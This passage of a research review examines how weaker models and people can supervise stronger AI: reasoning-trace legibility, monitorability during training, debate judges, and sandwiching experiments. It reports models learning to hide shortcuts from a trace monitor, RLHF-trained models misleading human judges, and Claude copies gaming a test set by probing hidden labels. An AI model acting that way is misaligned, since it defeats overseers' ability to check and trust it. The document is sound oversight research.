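| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Verifiers that are harder to fool, readable solutions |
| Equal | Strong provers, poor legibility, verifiers that do not improve |

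A very small verifier may be unable to check the prover's work at all. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier as large as the prover fails because the prover can predict the verifier's mistakes. Burns and colleagues raised the same concern about models imitating their supervisors. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding the tax by training one model only for correctness and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The translation could help a supervisor decide whether an answer is right, but it is less useful for monitoring because it would not show how the first model reached that answer.

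### Can a weak model finish a strong model's reasoning?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a weak model could use an unfinished trace, whereas the two approaches to legibility described so far ask a reader for a verdict. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B, neither of which was trained specifically for reasoning.

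The reader receives a problem and the opening part of a trace that led to a correct answer, then tries to finish the solution. Roytburg and colleagues repeat this with longer and longer parts, up to the whole trace, and average the results:

transfer utility = average of the reader's accuracy over all the lengths shown

If a reader is right 20 percent of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40 percent after half, 60 percent after three quarters and 80 percent after all of it, transfer utility is 50 percent. Two traces that end in the same answer can score very differently, because a trace scores well only if its earlier steps also help the reader.

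The table averages the three sets of problems with equal weight for eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 61% | 4,312 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 60% | 5,716 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 57% | 4,767 |
| QwQ 32B | 51% | 53% | 3,783 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 45% | 686 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 44% | 2,141 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 43% | 1,462 |
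| Magistral Small | 62% | 42% | 960 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came eleventh on transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a weak correlation of −0.35 between accuracy and transfer utility. With only 12 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size, and ranking the models by their averages across the three sets gives a correlation of only about −0.15. Kimi-K2, however, was third in accuracy and first on transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was fourth in accuracy and third on transfer utility. A capable model can therefore write traces that are useful to much weaker models.

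Trace length explains part of the pattern. The first tenth of an average OpenReasoning trace contains about 570 tokens, compared with about 70 for Gemma 12B. But after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the ranking remained similar, with a correlation of 0.73 to the original.

Size seems to matter less than training. Three of the model families include two sizes, and in each the larger model's traces were slightly less useful, by 0.6 points for GPT-OSS, 1.0 for Gemma 3 and 2.1 for Qwen3. The best and worst of the 12 models differed by 19 points. The families differ in many ways besides their reasoning training, and no model was tested both before and after it, so the comparison cannot show which part of the training is responsible.

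### Useful traces can also mislead

Roytburg and colleagues then had the weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. On maths problems that most of the reasoning models had failed, Phi-3-Mini rejected 81 percent of DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces but only 35 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. Because the two models did not fail on exactly the same problems, this difference is only limited evidence that transfer utility predicts monitoring.

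Most of that difference disappeared in a second test. Roytburg and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert mistakes into correct traces for a shared set of problems. Phi-3-Mini rejected 83 percent of the altered DeepSeek-R1 traces and 77 percent of the altered GPT-OSS-120B traces, so more useful traces were still easier to judge.

On the science questions, the pattern reversed. Phi-3-Mini caught none of Kimi-K2's wrong traces and 2.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 25 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 had been among the most helpful models when their answers were right. A reader that lacks the facts may accept a thorough explanation even when it is wrong. The negative correlation between how helpful a model's traces were and how often its errors were caught was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for length. The results therefore don't establish that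 helpful traces generally make science errors harder to catch, but there is no sign that they make them easier to catch either.

Maths is easier for a weak reader to check because the trace contains most of the information needed. A claim about a chemical reaction may depend on knowledge that is not in the text. Visible reasoning can therefore compensate for a supervisor's inability to find a solution, but it helps much less with gaps in the supervisor's knowledge, which often result from small size. If a strong model differs from its supervisor in both size and reasoning training, its trace may help only with the difference in training.

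### How monitorability changes during training

Reasoning training can also make traces more informative at first. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, through 800 steps of RLVR. Most of their tests added a hint to a question. A monitor then read the trace and tried to tell whether the hint had influenced the answer. They scored monitorability as

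monitorability = share of influenced answers flagged × share of other answers cleared

If the monitor flags 80 percent of the influenced answers and clears 75 percent of the others, the score is 0.60. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

The gains below are averages over both models on science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
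|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and only the full mixture of subjects produced a sizeable gain later. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best score within the first 300 steps, which includes any lucky fluctuation.

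Monitorability was not consistently related to capability. In the 4B model, it tended to fall as maths performance improved but rise as code performance improved. The choice of training data had a clearer effect. After 600 steps on the other subjects, the 4B model trained for another 600 steps on instruction-following tasks and reached a peak monitorability score of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the version trained without those tasks.

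Other results are less encouraging for larger training runs. The 1.5B model scored an average of 0.39 after training on easy maths problems but only 0.21 after training on hard ones. Raising its answer limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Developers of leading models need hard problems and long traces to make further progress, so they may get less of this benefit than Xiong and colleagues did.

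It is also unclear how much the scores reveal about the reasoning itself. As monitorability rose, the models attended more to the question, while their answers tended to attend less to the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", since their main test measures whether the trace reflects a change in the question. When they altered the end of a trace to see whether the answer changed accordingly, the results agreed with the main test on most tasks for the 4B model but less consistently for the 1.5B model.

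The experiment covers only part of a reasoning gap, because both models had already learned to write long traces before it began. The monitor also wasn't clearly weaker, since it was an ordinary 32B model, 8 to 21 times the size of the models it read. These differences help reconcile the results with those of Kirchner and colleagues, who trained for thousands of steps and measured whether people under time pressure could check a solution. Traces can mention hints more often even as their mathematics becomes harder to follow.

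### What could make traces less revealing?

Korbak and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to weaken the habits that make traces readable. Models learn to write like people during pretraining, and in RLHF people rate their outputs, but nothing in RLVR's reward keeps the text close to ordinary language. Small departures may be harmless after a few hundred steps, but developers are now devoting far more resources to this stage of training.

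Rewarding or penalising the trace itself carries a different risk, because the model can learn to change what it writes without changing what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. It happened in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

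- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the traces.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was actually growing. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change.

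Pressure on reasoning traces can also be indirect. The same parameters produce the trace and the final answer, so training that makes answers look good to raters may alter the trace too. Korbak and colleagues point out that showing traces to users, even with good intentions, could encourage developers to make the traces look safe.

A change of architecture could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. Some experimental models pass numerical states back through their layers many times before producing any text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a related technique called recurrent depth. Larger ordinary transformers may also come to need written reasoning less, though more slowly, because they can do more in a single pass. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less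 monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Training traces to be informative

Developers could try to restore what other training removes. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its trace helps to predict its output. For each question, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for one trace is

reward = [log(probability of the output given its own trace) − log(average probability of that output across all the traces)] / length of the output

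Suppose an output has a probability of 0.40 after its own trace, and 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 after three other traces. The average is 0.15, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.40/0.15), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be 0, because reading the trace would not help predict the output.

The method focuses on the least informative traces. It also limits how far the model can change the output that follows a given trace, which makes the model less likely to use ordinary words with a private meaning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

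In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. This lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on Emmons and colleagues' scale of 0 to 4. Their method then recovered 56 percent of this loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. On contest maths, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept 73 percent of the reduction.

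These results show that a developer can repair some damage without going back to long traces. They are weaker evidence about supervision across a gap, because GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model, judged the traces. A trace could also get a high reward by including the output early, without adding any steps that a weaker reader could check. Testing the repaired traces on readers like Phi-3-Mini would show whether those readers also benefit.

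### How durable is the advantage?

Visible reasoning gives supervisors an advantage, but that advantage depends on choices that developers keep changing. It is most reliable when a task needs a long series of dependent steps, the model has to write those steps down, and the supervisor knows enough to check them. In a transformer, only some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. Pretraining on human writing makes that text readable by default, but further training can make it less so. Methods like Anwar and colleagues' may slow this decline, but they cannot recover reasoning that a model no longer needs to write down.

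Experiments with today's small open reasoning models may therefore make supervision across a reasoning gap look easier than it will be later. Researchers could guard against this by testing each supervisor with and without the reasoning trace. The score with the trace shows how well supervision works while traces remain readable, and the score without it shows how well supervision would work if they became unreadable.

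## Do model supervisors behave like human ones?

Almost every supervisor in the experiments described so far has been a model, whether the gap came from scale or from reasoning training. One exception was Kirchner and colleagues' experiment with contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each maths solution. Models are cheap and quick to test, but the aim is to learn about people, so the results are useful only if a weak model succeeds and fails where a person would. A few experiments have used people as supervisors, and one has shown the same debates to people and to models.

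### Between the novice and the expert

The first design for experiments with human supervisors is sandwiching, which involves three parties. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues first tried it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

- Non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge or skill they need to do it reliably.
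- The model has most of that knowledge or skill, but does not reliably use it.
- Experts can do the task well, but they take part only at the end, when they score the result.

The model's ability is sandwiched between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without the experts' help, as everyone will have to do once models outperform the experts too. In most later supervision experiments, a small model replaces the non-experts and an answer key replaces the experts.

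Bowman and colleagues also used an answer key, and they let the non-experts chat with the model but not train it. The model had 52 billion parameters and had been trained with RLHF. One task used exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

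| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone. But each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one from each group because that person had beaten the model without help. The others saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not. Even when the four people's combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong on 19 percent of MMLU questions and 12 percent of QuALITY questions.

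The model was better informed than the participants but reasoned poorly. The participants learned to trust its facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. The gap therefore looked more like one of scale than one of reasoning, and people could make up for the model's poor reasoning by doing that part themselves. That would work much less well with a model trained to reason.

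### Did people check the model or fill in its gaps?

A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person cannot evaluate the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of four-option questions, and the model gets 60 percent right both on those questions and on the rest. A person who guesses on the rest scores 55 percent. A person who defers to the model on the rest scores 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 percent. These invented figures come close to the MMLU results.

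*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and concluded that something like this probably explains part of the gain. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. One would expect the opposite if careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes. Harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations, so this doesn't show that the questioning did harm. But a supervisor who relies on knowing things the model doesn't will lose this advantage as models learn more.

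Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants first read arguments for both answers, which did not help overall but did help when the model was wrong. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

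Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI system that outperformed them usually did worse than the system alone. A person supervising a stronger model needs to overrule it only when it is wrong, because overruling it when it is right makes the result worse.

### The same debates for people and models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far of human and model judges. They collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, with ten narrower subjects under each. Judges had to choose between a true statement and a false one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights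 in the 1970s or funded research into them and then gave up.

For people, the procedure had four steps.

1. The judge says which of two general statements is true, such as whether anyone has built a supersonic aircraft.
2. The judge answers the narrower question and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, a single copy defends an answer that the experimenters have assigned to it.
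4. The judge answers the narrower question again.

Asking judges for an answer before the debate shows whether they learned something from it or already knew the answer. Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 19 changed from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4 did the reverse, so accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Of the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Yet confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

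The consultancy result is troubling because AI users are usually in that position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user typically decides whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent to challenge it. But Carro and colleagues made the consultant defend the false statement half the time, while a real assistant usually tries to answer correctly, so their result is better evidence of how easily a model can mislead people than of how often it does.

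The models took part in the same kind of debate. The table shows their results when Carro and colleagues had not told them beforehand what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate group | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
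| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | +45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | +30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are larger than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 4's loss is borderline. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI, but that researchers should not assume it also helps weaker models.

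### Were people better judges, or did they start lower?

The leading models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points and people gained 16.3, but GPT-5.2 eliminated a larger share of its errors than people did. Its result is fragile because it comes from only 13 corrections and 2 new mistakes.

The human gain is probably also smaller than 16 points. Two other groups, totaling 232 people, judged debates in the same way, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points before they discussed their answers with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. Debate led 58 people to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, which is still good evidence that it helped. The main group started unusually low, so part of its larger gain may be a return to normal.

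Carro and colleagues tried to give the models a similar starting point by instructing them to hold either a true or a false general belief. This lowered their average accuracy to about 50 percent. GPT-4o then gained 7.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.9, about as much as people did. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed.

But the averages leave out a large difference between people and GPT-5.2. People who started with a false general belief raised their accuracy on the narrower question from 20 to 44 percent, while GPT-5.2, when told to hold the false belief, fell from 17 to 6 percent. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that would otherwise answer correctly is playing a role when it follows the first part of this instruction, so its failure to revise the assigned view may be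 weak evidence of how debate changes its own answers.

The ability gap also varied. The proprietary models were closest to Claude Opus 4.5, which leaves less for a debater to explain. The three small open models were much weaker, yet all became less accurate after debate. They had answered more questions correctly than people did at the start, so their trouble was in using the arguments. Much of this trouble came from a bias toward whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83 percent of the time when the correct side came first and 42 percent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect.

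A single scale from weak to strong therefore cannot describe these judges. On these topics, the average person knew less than a 4-billion-parameter model but gained more from a debate. An experimenter who chose a model because its score before the debate matched people's would get a judge that handles arguments much worse than people do.

The comparison is also limited because the questions came from only ten topics and tested factual knowledge, not the ability to follow long reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The models also differed in size, developer and training, so the results cannot show whether people judge more like smaller models or like models without reasoning training.

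### Several people and several copies

Groups of people also behave differently from groups of identical models. Carro and colleagues put people who had seen the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. If three people each have a 58.6 percent chance of being right and make mistakes independently, the majority should be right about 63 percent of the time. This is close to the 62.5 percent observed, which suggests that people's mistakes were fairly independent.

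Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, but the experiment's design made a gain unlikely. In each group, two of the three copies were told to hold the same belief, either the true one or the false one. After the debate, groups with a true-belief majority were right 95 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for groups with a false-belief majority, so the assigned beliefs largely decided the vote.

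Discussion gave clearer results. When seven copies of the same model discussed their answers, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. When the groups combined different models and each judge had a different persona, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. People became more confident after discussion but no more accurate. If developers plan to have several people review important decisions, one model queried several times is a poor stand-in for them.

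### More convincing without being more correct

A model can become harder for people to supervise without getting any better at its task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to judge answers about QuALITY stories, and ten students had ten minutes each to judge computer programs. A separate reward model or automatic rule replaced human raters during training, but people made all the final judgements.

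The table gives people's false acceptance rates.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model of human judgements on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Model of votes by chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. In the first row's experiment, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than guessing between two answers. They hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

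After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

The gap in ability hardly changed, so it cannot explain this result. The gap in persuasiveness did change, because the models were trained on an imperfect reward. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, which is closer to RLVR, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, contractors did make more mistakes when judging models trained this way, but the contractors had much less time.

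The training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the stories short. They estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and it was rewarded for answers that sounded right.

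Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used chatbot users' votes. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they kept the full story available throughout. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task or repeat the tests on people.

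Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They are better evidence about how people judge, because the answers and the mistaken approvals were real. They also include a rare measurement of how well an automatic substitute matches a person. A rule that approved programs if they passed two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between the true answers and people's verdicts. A crude substitute can thus reproduce human judgement quite well if it copies the way people check, which for these students usually meant running a few simple tests.

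### When people can check work they could not do

In the physics test *TheoPhysEval*, people supervised a model that may be better than they are. Experts found mistakes in their own solutions after the model, GPT-6 Astra, disagreed with them. The numerical answers were hard to guess, so the graders could mark a solution without following its reasoning.

The experts had probably missed the mistake mainly because they had no reason to look again, not because they were unable to find it, and the disagreement gave them a reason. The method misses mistakes that the expert and the model share, because nobody rechecks an answer they agree on. It also requires someone to have solved the problem already, and nobody will have done that for the work that most needs supervision.

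Chandra and colleagues also compared the models' errors. Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as using a formula for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made subtler mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when models were the judges. Human experts and model judges seem alike in this respect, though Chandra and colleagues didn't measure how often the experts missed each kind of mistake.

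In mathematics, people have begun to rely on proof checkers for results that few of them could have reached. The 2026 results that Chandra and colleagues list include a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and a proof of a conjecture about random networks. Both have formal proofs that a computer can check. Some people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical training. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

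A proof checker accepts or rejects proofs using a fixed program that applies a set of logical rules. This program contains far less knowledge than any language model and cannot search for a proof, but it can reject an invalid step by even the most capable prover, whether the prover's ability comes from size or from reasoning training. People still have to audit the formal statement, as in the dispute over OpenAI's results.

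How easily people can check a task may therefore matter more than the kind of gap. Someone with a proof checker can supervise a model across an enormous gap. Wen and colleagues' students could run programs, but a handful of tests is an incomplete check and could falsely reassure them. The people judging Carro and colleagues' debates had to rely on the arguments alone, because the instructions forbade them to look anything up.

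RLVR needs problems that a program can mark, so it should widen the gap most on tasks where people also have good checks, whereas more pretraining also adds knowledge that no program can verify. But reasoning training can improve a model at tasks it was not trained on, as developers hope, so people cannot count on having a check wherever the reasoning gap is wide.

### Which weak model is a person most like?

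A person, like a smaller model, lacks facts that a larger model has picked up from its training data, and neither can recover them through more reasoning. But a person's gaps are in different places. A small model has a little knowledge of almost every subject, while a physicist may surpass the larger model in one subject and know almost nothing about another. A small model trained on data similar to the larger model's is also unlikely to have the kind of outside knowledge that helped people in 2022.

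A person in a hurry resembles a reasoning model with a strict limit on how much it can write. On QuALITY questions, Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 48.6 percent with five minutes, while the published estimate for people with no time limit is 93.5 percent. That estimate is for groups rather than individuals, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. A model without reasoning training is a worse match because extra room to write may not help it, as with Kenton and colleagues' judges in 2024. The judge whose replies they later limited to fewer than fifty words is a better match.

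Small models can also predict what people will find readable, as Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier did for grade-school maths. But both the people and the small model had the knowledge the task required. No comparable result exists for a subject in which people lack the necessary concepts.

People differ from both kinds of model in other ways. Different people's mistakes seem to be more independent than those of copies of one model. Carro and colleagues' human participants abandoned false beliefs more readily than most of the models instructed to hold them, but a single persuasive adviser made the participants more confident without making them more accurate. People can also change how they supervise, by learning which of a model's claims to trust, consulting a specialist or building a proof checker. Most experiments give the weak model a fixed role and none of these options.

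Researchers could choose better stand-ins for human judges by comparing individual mistakes instead of average scores. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, which corrects for accuracy, would work as well for comparing a person with a model as for comparing two models. Carro and colleagues' published data include human and model judges on the same questions. The first estimates would be rough because there are only a few people per question, but they could show whether any of the eight models tends to be fooled by the same debates as people.

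## Do results from one kind of gap carry over to another?

Researchers find a supervision method on one pair of models and hope it will also work on other tasks and other models. If we are to learn anything about reasoning gaps from experiments on scale gaps, the method also has to work when the stronger model's advantage comes from a different source. Anthropic's study of automated researchers tested whether methods worked on new tasks and models, with mixed results.

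### The same models on a different task

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account of that study. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters and belongs to a later generation. The strong model is also a base model, whereas the weak one has had chat training, so this is only roughly a scale gap. Wen and colleagues chose the pair because the gap was wide, the weak model did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours, not because it resembled people supervising AI.

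The PGRs of 0.23 for people and 0.97 for copies of Claude came from a chat task, which was to predict which of two answers people prefer. The copies' work cost about $18,000. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test set. Some reran training with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, even if the method behind it was legitimate.

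Results on other tasks are a better guide. Anthropic applied the copies' two best methods to maths and code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on guesses the strong model made before any training, and these were much worse for code.

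The two models stayed the same, so the gap between them cannot explain the difference between 0.94 and 0.47. Any comparison of scale gaps and reasoning gaps should be judged against that difference. If an experiment on a single task found a PGR of 0.9 for one type of gap and 0.5 for the other, the difference would be no larger than the one Anthropic found by changing only the task.

Testing on harder questions did not reveal which methods did not use the supervisor. In maths, choosing the most common answer worked on the harder contest problems as well as on the training problems. So a method can pass a test on unfamiliar, harder data without any input from the supervisor.

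### From small models to a production model

Anthropic's unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 did not use the copies' best method. The announcement calls the method tested the most effective, but the full account identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78.

The method treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong. It asks the untrained strong model which answer it prefers, estimates how often the weak teacher errs on examples of that sort, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70 percent chance of being better, and the teacher chooses B. Suppose also that the teacher chooses B 60 percent of the time when B is better and 40 percent of the time when A is. Then

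chance that A is better = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The method overrules the teacher and trains the strong model towards A. If the strong model had no preference, the same calculation would give A only a 40 percent chance, and the method would follow the teacher.

Something like this second case seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. Its preferences on Anthropic's production data were too weak to correct many labels, and the method improved its score by only 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew by making it choose A or B immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. If so, methods that depend on a model's immediate guesses could also do badly across a reasoning gap, where much of the stronger model's advantage appears only when it can write out its reasoning.

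The trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it cannot show which change made the method fail. Transfer can also fail in the other direction. Methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, which weren't capable enough to benefit from them, but these methods might work on larger models. Developers who test only small models could therefore discard methods they will eventually need.

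A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success. It used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Each method had to improve several benchmarks at once, and when the copies worked on only one, the results did not generalise. The feedback came from benchmarks rather than a weaker model's labels, so this is evidence about the transfer of training methods, not of weak supervision. It still suggests developing supervision methods on several pairs of models from the start, including pairs with different kinds of gap.

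Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's general capability index, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, and the released model scored 72 percent. But the capability gap was only two points, and Sonnet 5 could learn from the audit which attempts had worked. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is the most important test for a method meant to carry over from ordinary models to reasoning models.

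### Putting the gap in the tasks

A different proxy avoids the weak model altogether. People can label easy problems correctly, so developers could train a strong model on those and hope that it does well on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this easy-to-hard generalisation by comparing a model's scores on hard problems after three treatments: no training, training on easy problems, and training on hard ones. They define the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as

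SGR = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

If a model solves 50 percent of hard problems before training, 58 percent after training on easy problems and 60 percent after training on hard ones, its SGR is 80 percent. SGR measures improvement from the strong model's score before training, whereas PGR measures it from the weak supervisor's score. SGR is therefore negative when supervision makes the model worse, but PGR can still be positive.

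SGR was usually between 70 and 100 percent. Ten high-school science questions in the prompt helped Llama 2 70B answer college questions about as much as ten college questions did. "Training" here includes both putting examples in a prompt and small amounts of fine-tuning. Ten questions can hardly teach college physics, so Hase and colleagues think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has.

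Model size made little difference to SGR, which was close to 100 percent for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The difference in difficulty between the easy and hard problems mattered more. On the college questions, SGR was 74 percent when the examples came from eighth-grade science tests and 57 percent when they came from third-grade tests.

Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones. In a test on science questions, Hase and colleagues assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong, models trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than models trained on hard ones. But the result may not hold for unsolved scientific problems, because the hard questions needed known answers for scoring and some of them may have been in the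 models' pretraining data.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less generalisation when they measured difficulty by what models find hard. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

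A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88 percent. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the distance grew, and eventually the trained models did worse than untrained ones.

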